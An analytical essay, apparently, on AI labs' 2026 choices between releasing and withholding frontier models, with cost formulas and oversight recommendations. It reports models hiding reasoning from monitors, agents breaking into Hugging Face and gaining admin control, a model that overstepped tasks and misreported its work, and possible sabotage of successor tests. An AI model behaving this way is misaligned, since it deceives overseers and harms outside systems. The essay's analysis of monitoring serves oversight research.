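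The pace of progress has therefore roughly doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have sped up progress by about 70%. That is less than a doubling, although METR's range easily includes one.

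In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. Users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Both figures could still be roughly right under Amdahl's law. If a model makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time. Employees would notice the 12-fold speedup on the work the model helps with, but the company's work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

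#### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may be where models improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. thezvi adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's own index and now matches it, so some of the change may be Anthropic catching up. METR also says the estimate could be too low for the coming year, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. It found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent this within 12 months, but its view of those limits changed several times during the review.

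Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

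METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration this time either, and that Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 in the documents for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

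METR called these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Fable 5.2 went on sale four days after METR published, so customers may since have received one of these models under another name. The July date makes it less likely that Model 2 is the model in Andrew Curran's 21 June post, but doesn't rule this out.

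### The Axios report of 24 November

Some of the people building models at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the next ones in-house, and others want to stop making them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies told Mills that both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, though some thought the problem was fixable.

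Her sources said that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and that a more capable model finds more ways to earn the reward without doing the job, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. They also said that some models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

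One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, for areas such as science and mathematics. Anthropic already uses Mythos in a similar way in its code scanner.

Mills does not name her sources, and she gives no test results that would show how uncontrollable the models were. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen of them cannot show what most employees think. Some of them feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills's article includes no response from the executives.

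Public evidence supports parts of the account. OpenAI acknowledges in its documents for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If OpenAI found this in a model it was willing to sell, the models it holds back could easily have the same problem. For the claim about raw ability, Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with help from an unreleased version of Claude. thezvi was still calling it a claimed proof in his review of GPT-6.2 Astra. The strongest claim, that staff could not contain some models at all, rests on the sources and on the incidents described below.

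Curran said that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to change in June, as models became more persistent. This is a personal impression, but it would mean the worry began in the same month as his post about a stronger Anthropic model. Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the public.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to the spokesperson, the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

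### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

The 2026 incidents support Anthropic's statement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Roughly 700 agents took part, communicating with one another and trying to hide what they were doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that the breach involved two models under test. The agents were not acting on a customer's request, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's own security tests, and at least one of those models had never been on sale.

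In another OpenAI case, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's own systems during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that another of the company's experimental models got into an Australian health system's database.

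OpenAI's customers may have had better protection than its own test systems. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that claim, and nobody can rerun the event to check it. But the claim is plausible, because labs turn off some safeguards during testing to see what a model can do, which can make the model more dangerous in testing than on sale.

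A defender of internal use could object that these incidents happened during testing, which every lab must do whichever option it later chooses. The defender could say they are a reason to test more carefully, and that a public launch would put the same model in front of millions more people. The objection is fair for misuse, since a criminal cannot jailbreak a model he cannot reach, but it is weaker for a model that oversteps on its own. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Those agents were close to the company's code and training systems, which few customers ever touch.

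#### Damage to the next model

Internal use has its own risk because the model may work on its successor. In the documents for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI describes how a research agent could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, introduce weaknesses into research software or give staff a misleading account of an experiment. Any of these can look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but if it gets past review, it can undermine the safety measures on later models.

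An agent might speed up a slow safety test by making it skip the hardest cases. The next model could then score better than it should, leading its developers to reduce monitoring and making the fault harder to find. This could happen without any plan to deceive if the agent simply valued a fast test over a strict one. Human review is the obvious protection, but Anthropic says it has fallen behind.

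#### What a pause achieves

OpenAI has paused training more than once since the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company ended the latest pause only after cutting off its most capable models' internet access. A lab can pause an internal model more easily than a public one because doing so doesn't break contracts or interrupt customers' work, and the lab can repair the test environment before starting again.

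However, a pause only helps once staff have noticed the problem, and OpenAI's staff at first missed the one inside its own systems. The lab must also be willing to lose time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that the company had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it lacked confidence in safety. Outsiders could see from its August pauses that OpenAI was willing to do this, but they could not make it pause for longer.

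### What else internal use costs

#### Theft

A lab that does not release a model avoids distillation and public jailbreaks, because outsiders cannot query it. Its weights can still be stolen, though. They may also be worth more to a thief than those of a released model, because defenders outside the lab have not been able to test the model's abilities or prepare for them.

One danger in OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra is that a research agent finds a chance to obtain passwords or model weights. The earlier security advice was mostly about stopping an intruder who uses an employee's account, but an agent may already have such an account. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had also added stricter isolation around internal development, which makes sense even for a model that will never have customers.

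#### A public and a government that cannot see

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research expected the most advanced AI systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A lab has strong reasons to keep a system internal. It can use the system to automate AI research, which depends on scarce and expensive people, and use the extra speed to win a race in which the first company may take most of the reward. Meanwhile, neither regulators nor competitors can see what the lab has. Stix and her colleagues warned that governments had limited time to respond before these practices became established.

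When Apollo wrote about internal use, it found almost no rules for it. California now has some and New York will soon follow, while the EU still exempts most internal use. Much else has gone as Apollo expected. As thezvi concedes, anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models this autumn could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Only the scores of unreleased models showed that the pace had changed. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

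This makes it harder for a government to make sensible decisions. Sam Altman told reporters in September that GPT-6 Astra had been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. OpenAI submitted the model because it was planning a release. Officials have no similar occasion to examine a model like Model 2, and may know about it only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

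Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, to check safety practices, report incidents and track figures like the 26%. That would help more than another published number. METR's review also shows how the arrangement could fail, since evaluators may see almost everything and then be unable to tell the public what convinced them. thezvi would like Congress to subpoena the full METR report. A regulator could receive it in confidence, as California receives its summaries, without giving competitors a guide to faster research.

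#### Power held by a few firms

Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reported. If such companies keep their best models to themselves, everyone else will have to compete using older ones. The companies would also have far more computing power to run their models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, estimates that the labs have about 10,000 times as much as ordinary users. His figure is a loose guess, but he is probably right that the gap is enormous. Stix and her colleagues worried that a company could build up this kind of power without anyone outside noticing.

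A lab can withhold its models only to a point, because training is expensive and a company with nothing new to sell will struggle to pay for it. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since its stock market debut in November. So far both labs have sold one strong model while using a stronger one internally. This preserves their income and most of the advantage of withholding, and they don't have to decide to withhold any model permanently. Simon Willison complained that Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 kept the benefits for its own research while denying them to rivals. His complaint applies more strongly to a model that rivals never see.

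Publishing the strongest models would spread that power more widely, but it would also spread their ability to attack computer systems, which is why labs restrict them. The proposal to sell products built on a hidden model would let more people benefit but do little to spread control, because the company would still decide which problems the model works on and for whom.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but shelved the release on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra and had sometimes not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authority or telling users about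 its work.

These faults are worse in combination, because a user can often correct an agent that does too much if it reports this honestly, but will not know what to correct if the report is wrong. OpenAI had also designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help, so people would have been checking its work less often.

Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower one for models its own staff use. The difference may be justified, since employees know the model is unfinished and their use is monitored more closely. But the faults found in the tests matter to anyone who gives the model access to real accounts, including employees. A company that decides not to sell such a model should therefore also reconsider who uses it internally.

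The effect on customers was modest. OpenAI sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, through its API, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving that model's predecessor. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut its prices for input and output text by 20%. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay did lose OpenAI some ground to its main competitor.

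It is not clear that GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also declined, and OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses before launch. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, but without comparable published scores for both, customers have to take OpenAI's word that it met a standard the earlier model did not.

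The case still supports withholding. OpenAI had a finished product, a launch date and a developer conference coming up, and it gave up the launch because of its own test results. A lab with a good smaller model to sell can do this, but one with a single model and investors waiting would find it much harder.

### Checks before staff use a model

The Hugging Face agents attacked during a test, before any employee relied on them for daily work. A lab should therefore count a model's first test with tools as its first use. Before that test, the lab needs to protect the files, cut the test environment off from the internet and turn on the monitors.

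The lab should then measure the model's hacking ability and its tendency to overstep, using both strict and unclear instructions, because staff will give it both. If the results are uncertain, the lab should set its controls for the highest plausible ability and relax them later, because OpenAI underestimated its model before the Hugging Face attack.

What comes next depends on what the model will be able to reach.

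| Use inside the lab | What the model can reach | What the lab should establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Study in a sandbox | Test material only, with no internet | Intruders cannot get the files, and monitors record every action |
| Assistant to selected staff | Whatever an employee shows it | It rarely oversteps and reports its work accurately |
| Agents with company accounts | Code, documents and internal systems | Monitors can block an action before it happens, and staff can stop all agents quickly |
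| Work on the next model | Training data, tests and training runs | Someone independent checks the results, and the lab can trace and remove what the model made |

Monitoring has to scale with the amount of work agents do. An automatic monitor checks every action agents take on Anthropic's systems before it goes ahead, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. That count alone is not enough to tell how many harmful actions got through. If the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and every block was justified, it missed about 215. If only one block in 100 was justified, it missed about two at the same catch rate. A lab can narrow the estimate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops.

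People also have to look at the worst cases. A slower system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. Because that is only one in 2,000, the automated review needs testing too. Reviewers should regularly read a random sample of the records it did not escalate.

When the lab uses the model for research on its successor, it should keep the model away from the tests that will be used to evaluate either one. It should label the code and training data that the model produces, so that staff can find and withdraw them if they later discover a fault. A different model can help check this output, but it may miss the same faults, especially if the lab trained both in similar ways. A person should read every line of any change to the safety tests, even if that slows the work.

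The lab also needs a list of who may use the model and a way to remove anyone on it within minutes. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so the list should record who would need a licence if another order arrived. Someone outside the research team should have the authority to stop all use, and the team should agree in advance on which findings would lead to stopping it. Those findings should include unreported actions and attempts to get around a block, since either may mean that the monitoring is already missing something.

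Outside evaluators should get access to the model before most employees do. The lab needs logs of which systems each agent accessed so that it can quickly tell the owner if an agent reaches someone else's system. It should also repeat the checks whenever it trains the model further, because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the version before it.

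## Comparing the options when another order is possible

The table lists nine release decisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made between June and November 2026. A launch to paying customers counts as public.

| Model | Date | First form of access | Days to public launch | Who imposed a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Public, with safeguards | 0 | US Commerce Department, which forced it offline three days later |
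| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 partners | 13 | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Public | 0 | No outside limit known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Public, with safeguards | 0 | Anthropic, through its safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Organisations in the Daybreak programme | Probably 7 or fewer | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Internal use only | Never launched | OpenAI |
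| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Testers, trusted partners and governments | 13 | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Public, with safeguards | 0 | Anthropic, through its safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Public, for paying customers | 0 | OpenAI, through its safeguards |

The date for Fable 5 comes from Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The software developer website TecAdmin (2026) gives the November dates and puts Argon's wider release on 13 October. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain. On 3 September Axios reported that paying customers would get the model "in the coming days", and a week later Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it broadly deployed.

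Nobody can measure the effect of the June order from these nine cases, because too much else changed in the same months. Models became better at hacking, and OpenAI gave one a Critical rating for the first time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the government finished its secret framework in August, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. Any of these could explain a cautious release. Staged release was also common before the order. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which began in April.

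Anthropic launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 straight to the public, though it should have been the most cautious of the three companies if fear of another order had been driving the decisions. In June it had promised to give government testers earlier access to its models, so officials may have seen these before customers did, but the dates in the table don't show whether this happened. OpenAI also became less cautious in one respect, selling GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers on the first day even though it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, as it had GPT-6 Astra.

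The government's influence is documented only for GPT-5.6. The Next Web (2026) described the model's preview as the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list, and as a step beyond the voluntary review Trump had set up on 2 June.

### How one order changes the next decision

Since June, a lab that launches a model without warning Washington risks losing it within hours, whereas before it risked little more than annoying officials. Warning officials is not enough to remove that risk, since Anthropic says it gave notice of Fable 5 several times. A lab needs officials to test the model and state their objections, preferably in writing, while the lab can still act on them.

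OpenAI got this kind of answer by showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do before launch, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The officials asked for a limited preview, which delayed public sales by 13 days but presumably lowered the chance of a sudden order.

There are two reasons to think a preview lowers that chance. RANE, a risk analysis firm, linked the June order to White House concern about China's access to the model, and limiting access to vetted partners addresses that concern more directly than a classifier does. A preview also gives skilled testers time to find weaknesses while few people can exploit them. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the public launch. If Amazon had received Fable 5 a week earlier, Anthropic could probably have trained the new classifier before launch and avoided the crisis.

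An order also gives labs more reason to keep new models secret, because Commerce is unlikely to send a letter about a model it doesn't know about. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A lab that does this still can't be sure its model will stay secret. More than two dozen people told Mills about unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models, and officials who first learn of a model from a news report may be quicker to assume the worst.

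Bad relations with one part of the government don't always lead to a new order. On 3 September, according to Semafor, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days earlier, and the Commerce Department took no action against it, so the company could still sell to everyone except the Pentagon.

### Whether an embargo slows development

Andrew Curran, whose June post started the speculation about a stronger Anthropic model, claimed that an embargo frees computing power and does not slow development. He is mostly right that development continues. The June order did not restrict training, and Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October. A serious setback would probably have caused a longer gap.

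Still, the order probably slowed Anthropic's research somewhat, since it locked foreign staff out of the company's best released models and diverted engineers to repairs. An interruption like this matters more as labs hand more of their work to AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI was recording 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the amount of work, not its value, but a lab that relies so heavily on agents would lose a lot if an order cut off the employees who direct them.

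An embargo of a few weeks does free computing power, but very little. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the model customers could switch to during the shutdown. Suppose Fable 5 used 10% of the lab's computers, every customer switched, and the price difference reflects the cost of running the models. The lab would then free 5% of its computers for 18 days, or about 0.9 days of its full capacity. If every customer left instead, it would gain 1.8 days. The 10% is invented and prices are a rough guide to costs, but the disruption could easily cancel out a gain of this size.

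A longer embargo would free more computing power, but the lab would lose sales that help pay for more computers. Curran's argument therefore works best for a lab with plenty of money from investors or its other models.

### Launching at once or previewing first

Suppose a lab could sell a model to the public tomorrow, or offer it only to partners for a while to reduce the chance of a government order. Comparing these options requires seven quantities.

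- *V* is what a day of public sales is worth to the lab, beyond what it would earn by selling its older model.
- *v* is the value of a day of partner access, measured in the same way.
- *d* is the length of the preview in days.
- *L* is the number of days of public sales that an order would cost.
- *C* is the one-off cost of an order, including refunds, emergency engineering and customers who never return.
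- *r* is the chance of an order if the lab launches at once.
- *r′* is the chance of an order if it previews the model first.

A lab that launches at once should expect to lose *r* × (*V·L* + *C*) to an order. A lab that previews first gives up (*V* − *v*)·*d* for certain and should expect to lose a further *r′* × (*V·L* + *C*). Previewing first is therefore better when

(*r* − *r′*)(*V·L* + *C*) > (*V* − *v*)·*d*.

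The left side is the expected loss that the preview avoids, and the right side is what the preview costs.

The June order lasted 18 days, so *L* = 18, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for 13 days, so *d* = 13. The values of *v* and *C* are invented. If partner access is worth a tenth as much as public sales, the preview costs 0.9*V* × 13, or 11.7*V*. If the one-off cost of an order equals ten days of public sales, an order costs 18*V* + 10*V*, or 28*V*. The preview is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an order by more than 11.7/28, or about 42 percentage points. If *C* is 40*V*, an order costs 58*V*, and the preview has to cut the chance by more than about 20 points.

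The next table gives the required cut for other lengths of preview and other one-off costs, with *L* and *v* unchanged.

| Length of preview | *C* = 0 | *C* = 10*V* | *C* = 40*V* | *C* = 100*V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 35 points | 23 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| 13 days | 65 points | 42 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 30 days | Never worthwhile | 96 points | 47 points | 23 points |

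A 30-day preview, the longest period of government access in the executive order, is hard to justify on these numbers unless another order would be very damaging. The lab can avoid much of the delay if government testers examine the model while the lab is still finishing its own tests and safeguards, because only the days by which a preview delays the public launch count towards *d*.

#### How likely an order is

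The preview can reduce the chance of an order by at most the chance that existed without it. In the table of releases, five models went straight to the public, and the government ordered one of them offline, which suggests a chance of about 20%. At that chance, a 13-day preview is not worthwhile when *C* is 10*V*. When *C* is 40*V*, it falls just short of being worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely.

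One order in five launches is very little evidence, though. By the standard statistical method for small samples, the true chance of an order could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The chance also varies with the model and the lab. Opus 5 was probably a less likely target than Fable 5 because Anthropic had not presented it as a Mythos-class model. A lab with bad relations in Washington may face a higher risk than a competitor with a similar product.

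The cases provide even less evidence about *r′*. None of the models with a partner stage received an order, but neither did the four that Anthropic and OpenAI launched without a partner stage after June. GPT-5.6 is also a poor test, because officials had asked for the preview and so had little reason to impose another restriction.

#### What the formula simplifies

The formula slightly understates the value of a preview because it assumes that an order during the preview would cost the lab full public sales, when it would cost only partner sales. It may also understate that value by assuming that customers who could not buy during the preview never make up for it. A company that delays a large software project by two weeks may spend just as much once it starts.

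The length of the order matters more than either simplification. The only order so far lasted 18 days and ended after intensive talks. If the next one lasted 90 days and *C* were 10*V*, the preview would need to cut the chance of another order by only 12 points. A lab that expects to struggle in negotiations should therefore value a preview more than a lab that expects a quick settlement.

### Adding internal use

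Serving customers uses computing power that the lab could otherwise use for research. If that computing power is worth *k* per day of public sales, the net gain per day is *V* − *k*.

Partners use computing power too. TecAdmin lists the same price per token for the public Fable 5.2 and for Mythos 5.2, which only verified organisations can use. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a partner programme with a tenth of the sales uses about a tenth of the power. Its net gain is then a tenth of *V* − *k*, and the lab can use the earlier formula with both values divided by ten.

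If *k* is 0.3*V*, the lab loses less from the 13-day preview because its researchers can use the spare computers while the public waits. The required cut in the chance of an order falls from 42 to 36 points when *C* is 10*V*, and from 20 to 16 points when *C* is 40*V*.

Once *k* exceeds *V*, the lab gains more from its own use of the computers than from selling access, so keeping the model internal is best on financial grounds alone. The threat of an order lowers that threshold only slightly. If a model would be on sale for 75 days and the chance of an order is 20%, internal use is better when *k* is above 0.97*V* if *C* is 10*V*, or above 0.89*V* if *C* is 40*V*. The risk of an order against sales is therefore a weak reason to withhold a model that the lab would otherwise want to sell, and weaker still if the order also covers staff, as it did in June.

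Restricted access always ranks between the other two options in this calculation, because partners pay the public price and use power in proportion. A lab would choose it to lower the risk of another order or of misuse, or because partners will pay more for a version with fewer safeguards.

It is not publicly known whether *k* is close to *V* at any lab. Anthropic cut its prices with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that public sales were still worth more to them than using the same computers for research, since a company that valued research more would have little reason to attract extra customers. The evidence is weak, because the models may have become cheaper to run, or each company may have feared losing customers to the other.

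### Revenue, computing power and rivals

#### Revenue

Labs rarely disclose what a single model earns, so outsiders can only try plausible figures. Suppose a model brings in $20 billion a year, and during an order all its customers would move to an older model at half the price. The lab would lose sales at a rate of $10 billion a year, so *V* is about $27 million a day. A 13-day preview would cost about $320 million. An 18-day order would cost about $490 million in lost sales, plus about $270 million if *C* is 10*V* or $1.1 billion if it is 40*V*.

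Losing a small share of customers would be enough to make *C* as high as its second value. If 5% of them left for two years, the lab would lose about 37 days' worth of sales. Business customers could reasonably leave after an order, because moving their software back to a model that may disappear again is a risk for them too. The lab can reduce *C* by helping customers prepare a substitute, since those who barely notice the interruption are less likely to leave.

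#### Shareholders

Investors' reactions can add to the financial damage from an order. Anthropic went public in November, so its shareholders would now learn immediately if it lost a flagship model, and its share price might fall. That makes a preview more attractive, but shareholders may also dislike the delay and press the company to earn revenue quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company had already filed a draft of its listing documents when its chief executive called for slower progress.

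OpenAI has more time before it faces public shareholders, but it still has to persuade investors. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had postponed its listing until next year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If an order during the fundraising lowered that valuation by even 1%, the $12.5 billion loss could far exceed the lost sales. Investors would bear much of that loss, and it might reverse when the order ended, so *C* should not include all of it.

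#### Computing power

The value of spare computing power depends on whether the lab has something useful to do with it. A lab with a large training run waiting for computers can use it at once, while a lab whose researchers are waiting for people to check results gains much less. OpenAI's pauses in training show that *k* can fall suddenly. A lab that has stopped its largest runs for safety reasons can use some of the idle computers for safety tests and rent out the rest.

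#### Rivals

A delay hurts a developer more when competitors release models frequently. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75. A 13-day preview therefore takes up about a sixth of a typical flagship's time on sale, including the first days, when the model is most likely to be the best available. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out and, according to Bloomberg, claimed that the new model beat the strongest Fable on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

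Google nevertheless used another preview that month. TecAdmin reports that Google gave cyber defenders Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, in late October and released it to the public on 10 November. Google earns money from many other products, so it can probably afford a delay more easily than a company that depends on its newest model.

Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government orders, so the closer these models are to the frontier, the more customers a lab may permanently lose during an order. The time open models take to catch up also limits what a lab can achieve by withholding a model on safety grounds. If an open model with the same dangerous abilities will appear in six months, withholding gives defenders about six months to prepare.

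It is hard to say how far Chinese developers lag behind American labs. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, a Chinese model released on 16 November at $1.50 and $4.50 per million tokens, costs less than a fifth as much as Fable 5.2. Alibaba has not released its weights, so it competes on price but not on openness. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks Chinese developers are too far behind to threaten the American lead even if the American labs slow down, but he relies on general impressions of the frontier and gives no measured lag. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking ability ended much sooner than Anthropic had predicted, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates of how long any lead will last.

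### Common limits on development

A lab that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a lab that does not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan: outside evaluators would work inside each company, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

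Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents acting against their developers' wishes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If both estimates are right, companies would need to agree far faster than governments usually negotiate. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

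In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that part of the risk depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A legal requirement would affect competitors equally, at least within one country, so a cautious lab would lose less by holding back a model.

#### Perplexity as a limit

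Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests comparing models by how well they predict text. Before a model learns to hold a conversation or carry out tasks, its developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of data, a stage called pretraining. If it gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, its log-perplexity is

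−(log *p₁* + … + log *pₙ*) / *n*.

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training.

On that test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI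 may not be testing for them.

He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which are becoming less reliable. NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026) reported that Sam Altman publicly supported the proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

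Perplexity measures progress in pretraining but not in the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason and use tools. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become much more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, and the effectiveness of a limit would depend heavily on which ones are used.

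Scores are also difficult to compare between companies, because labs split text into tokens differently and train on different data. A common test set would solve part of the problem, but a lab that trained on similar text could get a better score without having a more capable model. Labs would have little reason to do this deliberately, because a better score would make them look closer to the limit. The more worrying error is a score that understates a model's capability because the test does not resemble the data on which the lab concentrated.

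thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Regular figures like these, even if imperfect, would give governments some warning about models that labs have not announced.

#### What limits would do to the comparison

A shared limit would make waiting cheaper because more customers would wait if no competitor could launch a stronger model during the preview. If the lab later recovered half of the sales it postponed, the cost of a 13-day preview would fall from 11.7*V* to about 5.9*V*. The required cut in the chance of an order would fall from 42 to 21 percentage points, or from 20 to 10 with the higher value of *C*.

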